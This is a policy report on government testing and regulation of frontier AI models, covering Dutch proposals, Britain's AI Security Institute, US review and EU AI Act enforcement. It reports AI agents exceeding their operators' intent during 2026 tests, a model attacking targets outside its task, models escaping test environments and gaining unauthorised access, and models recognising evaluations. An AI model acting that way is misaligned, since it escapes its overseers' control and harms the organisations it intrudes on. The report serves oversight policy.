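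The AIV got the strategy it wanted, but little else that the cabinet was not already planning. Its advice was also not designed for a model that acts outside its operators' control. Strictly enforcing EU rules would help with such a model only to the extent that the rules cover it.

### A licence for autonomous machines and a plan for growth

In November 2025 Clingendael recommended a stricter measure, a licence for autonomous capabilities with both civil and military uses. The advice concerns drones and robots more than the training or release of general models. It fits Clingendael's doubts about compute thresholds, because the licence would depend on what a system can do. The closest cabinet policy, a plan to use export controls on such applications, would not stop anyone from developing or using them in the Netherlands.

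The AI Deltaplan, published in the same month, argues that without large, long-term investment the Netherlands will lose both competitiveness and control over AI, as Dutch News' *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive* (2025) reports. It calls for a special economic zone with temporary exemptions from existing rules, and a city where companies can deploy self-driving cars and delivery drones on a large scale. It also proposes two national bodies, an AI Impact Institute and an agency for disruptive innovation known as NADI.

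The coalition agreement promised to set up NADI quickly, and in November 2026 the government presented it as a future source of finance for Dutch AI companies. Dassen also supports NADI, but objects that the government's accounting rules would keep it from making the risky early investments it is meant to make. The other body has since become the Delta Institute's "AI Impact and Safety Institute", and the national budget still had no money for the Deltaplan in June 2026.

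The cabinet responded to the plan in *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), published on 6 November 2026, the same day as its own vision. *Europe2031* describes what could happen if Europe's AI strategy lacks ambition. The cabinet took from both documents the message that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their own future.

The ZZD-coalitie, a civil-society group for "careful and caring" digitalisation, complains that the Deltaplan and Europe2031 shaped the cabinet's vision while the cabinet ignored the wider public. It objects above all to the assumption that more AI and more data centres are desirable. In 2025 the group and more than 700 citizens and experts called for transparency, public AI infrastructure and councils in which citizens take part. The government plans a public consultation in 2027 and 2028 on the opportunities and limits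 of AI, but it will already have chosen its general course by then.

### Where the proposals agree and conflict

Dassen, the AIV and the Deltaplan all call for Europe to depend less on American AI. The cabinet shares the concern and confirmed, in response to MPs' questions, that the Netherlands relies on American suppliers for the most advanced models. This is the easiest point on which to build a majority, but it does little for safety by itself. A European frontier model could escape control just as an American one could, and a government that had paid for it would have a new reason to be lenient. Dassen tries to avoid this by encouraging specialised systems, such as those for cancer research, while regulating powerful general models more strictly. He would even hold back development when policy cannot keep up.

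The proposals conflict most over rules. Dassen wants a stricter AI Act and the AIV wants firm enforcement of the existing one, while the Deltaplan calls for exemptions from some rules. These exemptions would cover drones and self-driving vehicles, which are similar to the machines that Clingendael wants to license. A government could do both, for example by exempting delivery drones in one city and requiring a permit for models with an obvious military use, but it would need someone who can tell the two apart.

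The proposals on expertise differ more than they appear to. Dassen's council would advise ministers, the Delta Institute's body would inform politicians, and the AIV's point of contact would coordinate diplomacy. None of them would examine a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Dassen comes closest to asking for this, writing that official institutes with a mandate should test models such as Anthropic's Mythos before launch. But in his list of requests he asks for an independent European body to assess "high-risk" systems, a category the AI Act defines mainly by a system's use. A general-purpose model like Mythos could therefore reach the market without that body assessing it.

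## Government testing and monitoring of models

Since November 2023, Britain has had a body that examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities, the AI Security Institute (AISI). None of the Dutch proposals would create such a body. According to *Artificial intelligence update* by the British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), AISI grew out of an international summit at Bletchley Park and was the first body of its kind in the world.

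### How the British institute works

AISI is a research organisation within the government's science ministry. It has over a hundred technical staff, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The government gave its predecessor, a task force, an initial 100 million pounds in 2023. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But no law requires developers to give AISI their models. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that AISI depends on the companies' cooperation and on its ability to attract talent.

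AISI therefore obtains models by agreement, some before release and some after. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to parliament by Narayan (2025).

The arrangement came under strain in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month without giving any organisation outside the United States access to it. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), which cites The Telegraph. The next day Narayan announced that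 AISI had retained its access and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports. He attributed the continued access to weeks of talks with the American government and the developers.

AISI tests a model by connecting it to a simple program that lets it use tools, giving it a task, and limiting how many tokens (short pieces of text) it may use. It repeats each task several times because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Much of the published work concerns hacking. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI also tests for deception and for self-replication, in which a model copies itself without human help.

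AISI works with the companies and the national security community, so they can learn of a problem long before anyone else. The public sees only what AISI publishes. When an MP asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI their latest models before release, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a running commentary on models under test. In September, Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the committee's request to meet AISI had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

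If the results are bad, AISI can warn ministers and tell the developer, which may then improve its safeguards. AISI cannot forbid a release, and ministers have no special power to do so either. In October Narayan could only urge companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. AISI and other organisations reported incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) went beyond what their operators intended. In AISI's case, the testers had deliberately given the agent internet access. Narayan told parliament that AISI had stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring its evaluations in real time and isolating its test systems better.

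### What AISI found in 2026

The most detailed results concern cyber attacks. The simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at these 73 per cent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

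Since a real intrusion takes dozens of steps in sequence, AISI also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview, given up to 100 million tokens per attempt, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

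AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published its test results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement between versions could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. It was therefore probably more capable, which shows that a test result can go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

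Both simulations are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off an alarm. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI also measures how fast these abilities grow. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of several narrower hacking tasks, then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the figure for the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. The precise rate is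 uncertain, because AISI has timed human experts on only some of the tasks and just six tasks take eight hours or more. There is little doubt that the figure is rising, since leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had concluded that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month AISI reported that in some simulated runs, an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off had attacked targets outside its task without being asked to. This result matters more for loss of control than AISI's tests in the spring, which measured what models could do when told to attack.

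At the end of November, AISI's directors gave a broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), parts of which Burnham read to MPs. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that no reliable evidence shows that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The warning is expert judgement that no scored simulation could settle, but it had more visible political effect than any of the test results. Burnham cited it when he called for an international agreement on AI.

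### Whether a test has changed a release

There is no public sign that an AISI finding has stopped or delayed a model's release. AISI had access to Mythos and a sister model, Fable, before their release, and a minister told the House of Lords that this had served to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos, but through its own programme. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections before release, citing the capability level the model had reached under the company's own framework.

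The American government made the firmest known interventions. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It also blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns and restored access only after weeks of negotiation, as The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports. The White House made the request to OpenAI and the Commerce Department imposed the block, and both have far more power over the companies than a testing institute has.

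AISI may have had more influence than is publicly known. One of its tasks is to help developers strengthen a model before release, and a company that repairs a safeguard after a private warning has little reason to announce it. Without such announcements, parliament cannot tell whether the institute is preventing harm or only describing it. This would be much easier to judge if a short public note after each launch stated what AISI recommended and what the developer did in response. The note could leave out anything useful to an attacker.

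### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

In July 2025 Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told an MP who had asked about mandatory testing that the British government would bring forward AI legislation, in line with its election manifesto. By January 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, would no longer speculate about a bill. In April Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the main reason for not requiring safety assessments in advance. He argued that AI has so many applications that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use. For example, a financial regulator would deal with AI in banks and a medical regulator with AI in hospitals.

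Supervision by sector regulators makes sense for most AI, but it fits frontier models badly. The summer's incidents all arose in testing or development, before the models were put to any use that a sector regulator could supervise. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

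Narayan gave the government's reply to those incidents in a statement on 7 September. He listed 115 million pounds for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also described new security advice and a bill to protect essential services against cyber attacks, but he did not list a frontier AI bill. In his view, known security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

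If that is right, developers don't need new safeguards, but someone has to make sure they use the existing ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all failed to use them voluntarily. The argument therefore supports a legal duty to use them at least as strongly as it supports having no such duty.

In his October speech, Narayan offered a better defence of testing first. He said early laws to protect children in British factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. A government that passes an AI law before it has people who understand the models may likewise be unable to enforce it. However, AISI now has expertise but, unlike the factory inspectors, still has no law to enforce.

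Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a new AI bill because of the "scale and seriousness" of the threats that AI poses to human rights. In February, regulators had warned the committee that statutory powers alone cannot deal with the harms of AI, and had asked for more money and closer cooperation.

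In November the House of Commons committee for business and science proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill in more detail. The committee identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal power to access models and no duty to report incidents and near misses. It wants a new regulator that could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator is sensible because companies may tell scientists things they would not tell an inspector who can punish them, and because AISI would not have to defend a past approval when it finds a new problem.

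The British government would not support a private bill to ban superintelligence but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. At the end of November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked other countries to agree on four principles. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain has not yet put that principle into law.

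### The American centre and four smaller institutes

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

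A month later an executive order made CAISI's position less clear. President Trump asked companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release, but the government had not yet set up a framework for this when KEYT reported on it in June. Some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI continued to test models, but its results now go to other parts of the government instead of the public, according to Catenaa's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*. This is a loss for the Netherlands, which could use published American test results for free.

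The White House also planned to review only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. The plan would exclude open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release if a review finds a security risk.

The American government, unlike AISI, can delay the leading developers' products. Company participation is officially voluntary, but a firm that has seen the government block a competitor's model will probably be reluctant to refuse a test.

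Several other countries have built smaller institutes, usually by adding a team to an existing organisation:

- **Japan** set up its institute in February 2024 within a public agency for information technology. Much of its early work consisted of guides that tell companies how to evaluate their own systems.
- **Singapore** gave the task in 2024 to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. It has led joint tests with other countries of how models behave in different languages.
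- **South Korea** opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state electronics research laboratory. The country's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute, so it has a firmer legal basis than AISI.
- **Canada** also started in November 2024, with 50 million Canadian dollars for five years. Part of the money pays for research at existing institutions.

None of the four has a record of published frontier tests comparable to AISI's, but they show that an institute can be useful without one. For example, an institute can check whether safeguards that work in English also work in another language, where a developer in California may not notice a failure.

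### The limits of testing

The most common objection to AISI is that developers can refuse testing. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* counters that this may have been an isolated decision, since OpenAI had just let AISI test Astra and Anthropic had provided Mythos Preview in April.

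The White House's request later that month made this reply less convincing, but it also exposed a problem with Newton-Rex's remedy. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, so a reluctant company would lose its British customers if it refused. The law would work less well if the American government forbade the company to share the model, because the company would then have to stay out of Britain. Mandatory testing would still be an improvement, though which models Britain could test would depend on its relations with Washington.

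A more technical objection is that models recognise tests. OpenAI added a warning about this to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the model's launch. The company wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider it together with the evidence that the model notices when it is being evaluated. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes discusses how it will be graded, but a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour.

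The objection is much weaker against a result like the one for The Last Ones, because a model may hide an ability but cannot complete a 32-step attack without having it. The objection applies more strongly to tests of how a model tends to behave. The summer's incidents complicate these tests further, because some of the models had been told that they were in a simulation and still believed it after they had reached the real internet. Tests would therefore need to show both that a model behaves well whenever it thinks the situation is real and that it can tell when the situation is real.

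Tests also become too easy. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can no longer calculate the length of task the best models can handle. Such results still establish a minimum level of capability, which is enough to justify a warning, but they cannot show which of two strong models is more dangerous or how fast models are improving. AISI's response is to build harder simulations with active defences. It will have to keep doing so, and each new simulation takes expert time, during which the models improve.

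Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access, might ease some of these problems. They could follow a model through training and internal deployment, which pre-release tests mostly miss, and could see the company's monitoring records. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

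The pledges are voluntary, however, and much depends on the terms under which evaluators work. An evaluator is more like a consultant than an inspector if it needs the company's permission to publish, or if the company can dismiss it after an unwelcome finding. A government could improve on this by choosing the evaluators itself and giving them a legal right to report to it. The British parliamentary committee's proposal would move toward this by applying safeguards while companies are still developing a system.

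### What a small country could afford

A small country cannot copy AISI, and AISI's experience suggests that it should not try. AISI has more than a hundred experts and the largest budget of any such body, yet its narrow tests still reached their ceiling and it lost access for several weeks. Canada's budget of ten million Canadian dollars a year, or roughly six million euros, is a more realistic model for the Netherlands, where the cabinet is still studying whether to set up an institute. This amount would pay for a few dozen specialists at most.

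Running the tests would cost relatively little. Ten attempts at The Last Ones use at most a billion tokens, which a ministry can easily afford. The main expense is the staff who design a realistic simulation, keep the model from getting out of it and interpret the results. A small institute could save much of this cost by borrowing expertise from abroad. Burnham has offered to open AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries, and a few Dutch specialists working in London would learn more in a year than they could by starting from scratch in The Hague.

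The Netherlands should spend its own money mainly on tests it can run without permission. Open-weight models are an obvious choice, since the American review was set to leave them out. The Netherlands can also test closed models for Dutch uses after release, as an ordinary customer. It would still learn about the newest closed models only when a developer or a larger country chose to share them, and a bigger budget would do little to change that.

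## The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The Netherlands cannot force a foreign developer to open a closed model for inspection, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models that companies offer in Europe. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which are a small part of the AI Act. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models bind developers directly, so the Dutch parliament did not have to pass a law to bring them into force.

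### Which models the rules cover

The Act has two classes of model. The first, general-purpose AI models, can do many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The second, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, match the most advanced models in capability. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

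A developer can estimate its position before training starts:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the way training works. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

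6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is far above the lower threshold and 10 per cent below the upper one, which it would cross if it were trained on 16.7 trillion tokens. The upper threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so later rounds of training also count. A developer that used a little over 10^24 FLOP to refine the model would cross it without adding any text to the first round.

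Unlike dense models, many recent models send each token through only some of their parameters, and only those count in the formula. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the same text, half as much as the dense model, although it is ten times as large.

The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which helps because compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

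Few Dutch companies will ever train a model with close to 10^25 FLOP, but many adapt other companies' models. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the dense model above, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A Dutch firm that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals will normally use far less compute.

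### What the developer has to do

If the developer of the dense model adds enough training text to cross the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of doing so or of learning that it will. Developers usually plan the size of a training run in advance, so the notification can come before the model is finished.

The developer then has to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It has to assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. Like every provider of a general-purpose model, it must also keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that publishes the weights still has the duties for systemic risk, according to Arab48's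 *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Companies that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but most of those models are no longer near the frontier.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that developers have to address, including loss of control, cyber attacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Loss of control is therefore an explicit category in the EU's rules, but not in the Dutch international strategy of July 2026.

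The developer does not need permission at any stage. It notifies the Commission, tests the model, documents the results, and releases the model when it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission can intervene after release, or earlier if it learns of a problem, but the developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in a few general sentences. Independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to make them workable, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the third is specific to models with systemic risk.

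A company that follows the code's safety chapter writes a framework that states in advance which levels of risk it will accept, how it will measure them, and which safeguards it will add as a model becomes more capable. By the time it releases the model, it sends the AI Office a report on the model that explains why it considers the risk acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but nobody has to approve it. The company also chooses its own risk limits. The AI Office can object that a limit is too generous, but the code gives no numerical threshold for deciding whether it is.

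Under the code, companies should also have outside experts test their models, with some exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act. That goes a little further than the Act's articles, which require evaluation but not specifically by outsiders. A company that has not signed the code could try to argue that good internal tests are enough.

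Signing is voluntary. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while other companies have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed. Meta refused in July 2025, on the grounds that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. (The more than 180 organisations that the Commission announced in August 2026 signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

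Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission warned companies that do not sign to expect more scrutiny. Signatories also get regular contact with the regulator through a taskforce. According to BDO's *EU AI Act*, the AI Office chairs the taskforce, which met in January and March 2026 to discuss problems in applying the code. These meetings help both sides, but a regulator that has helped companies interpret their duties may later find it awkward to fine them for misinterpreting them.

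### What the Commission can do

The Commission usually starts by requesting information. It can fine a provider that does not answer or gives incomplete or misleading answers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also do so after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts with at least one from every member state. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel adopts alerts by simple majority, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The AI Office may refuse their request.

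The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, at the level the developer's own employees have or higher. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for a company to prepare the model for the test. It may appoint outside experts, but must first consider whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous twelve months. Because the field is so small, this could rule out some of the best people.

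The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious harm and the Commission has made a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act, it can keep the model off the market before formally opening a case. In an ordinary case that may end in a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

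The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of 100 million euros, it is 15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. The Commission has imposed fines of this size on technology companies before. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of 890 million euros under another law, the Digital Markets Act, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) notes.

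A large developer might treat a fine of 600 million euros as a cost of launching early. Losing the European market would hurt it much more, but would also hurt the European companies and public bodies that use the model. The Commission would find it easiest to justify blocking a new model that few customers depend on yet.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so he may have seen the requests when they arrived.

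Mondaq describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Much of this first round was therefore about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

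The summer's incidents gave the safety questions more weight. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, besides the intrusion at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, and that Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test. A week earlier, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

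In mid-October Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeated the report but could not confirm it. "Investigating" was probably too strong a word. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen still described opening investigations as a possible next step when she announced the questions. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine, or any restriction on a frontier model.

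Virkkunen also said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If so, the effectiveness of the reporting duty is limited by how well the companies monitor their agents.

Three problems could keep the Commission from going much further. The first is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say this leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing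 phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

The Commission's position is strongest for models already on sale in Europe, because developers have to manage the risks of these models throughout their life, and that can reasonably include what happens in further testing. It is weaker for a model that no customer has yet been able to use. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials, and a model that breaks out of a closed environment was not meant to be in such a trial. Two OpenAI models were involved in the Hugging Face incident and only one was on the market, so the Commission might have a good case about that model's part in it.

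Even on the narrow reading, a company would need to deal with the behaviour before offering the second model in Europe. The Act may never apply to a model that its developer uses only internally, outside Europe.

The AI Office is also short of people. It employs around 125, which Benifei considers far too few for the risks. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the number working on safety earlier in 2026 at 40, well under half the number of technical staff at the British institute. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, but it will also need people who can run them.

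The last problem is that American law can prevent the EU from testing American models. After American export-control orders, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. Access was voluntary then but is now compulsory for models on the European market. But if American law forbids a company to share a model, the company will have to keep it out of Europe, just as it would have to keep it out of Britain under a British testing law, and the Commission will learn nothing about it.

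### What the Omnibus delayed

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026, as originally planned.

The delay applies to high-risk systems, the Act's category for AI in sensitive uses. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the rules for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

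The delay benefits the customers of frontier model developers much more than the developers themselves. A Dutch employer's recruitment software, for example, does not have to meet the Act's requirements for human oversight and data quality until December 2027, even if it runs on a frontier model. The delay therefore weakens protection against everyday errors and careless reliance on AI more than protection against loss of control.

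The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may offer or use them in the EU. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This is more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on systemic risk. The higher rate applies to all practices the Act forbids outright, whereas a developer of frontier models who breaks the systemic risk rules breaches a duty of care.

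### Who supervises what in the Netherlands

The Act separates models from the systems that companies build with them, and different authorities supervise the two.

| What the authority supervises | Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | The model behind ChatGPT | AI Office |
| Systems from the same company as the model | ChatGPT itself | AI Office |
| Systems built into very large platforms or search engines | An assistant in a large social network | AI Office |
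| Most other systems | A Dutch firm's recruitment software that runs on an American model | National authorities |
| Systems used by EU institutions | A translation tool at the European Parliament | European Data Protection Supervisor |

In Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024), the Dutch cabinet told MPs that it and other countries had pressed during the negotiations for the models to be supervised at EU level. It argued that supervision takes specialist knowledge and money that are better pooled. That was a sensible choice for a country with few experts, but it means the Netherlands now has to persuade the AI Office to act when the Dutch government is worried about a model.

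The cabinet needs a national law for the remaining systems. Its bill was open for public consultation from 20 April to 1 June 2026. According to Rijksoverheid, existing supervisors would each oversee AI in their own field, so that companies mostly deal with authorities they already know. Where there is no obvious supervisor, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, would take on the task and get a board member specifically for AI. The AP would coordinate the supervision together with the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the inspectorate for digital infrastructure.

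This resembles the British approach of leaving AI to sector regulators, except that the Dutch supervisors would all apply the same Act and the AI Office would supervise the underlying models. Coordination will still be difficult when the same assistant gives faulty advice in a bank, a school and a hospital, because each of the three supervisors may see only a small problem when the cases together form a large one that the AI Office should examine. The AP and RDI could help by collecting such cases and sending them to the AI Office.

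Member states had to designate their supervisors by 2 August 2025, but the consultation on the Dutch bill closed ten months after that deadline. After consultation, a bill still has to go to the Council of State, which advises on legislation, and pass both houses of parliament. The bans on manipulative AI and other forbidden practices have applied since February 2025. Aerdts described this situation to MPs in June as a "vacuum".

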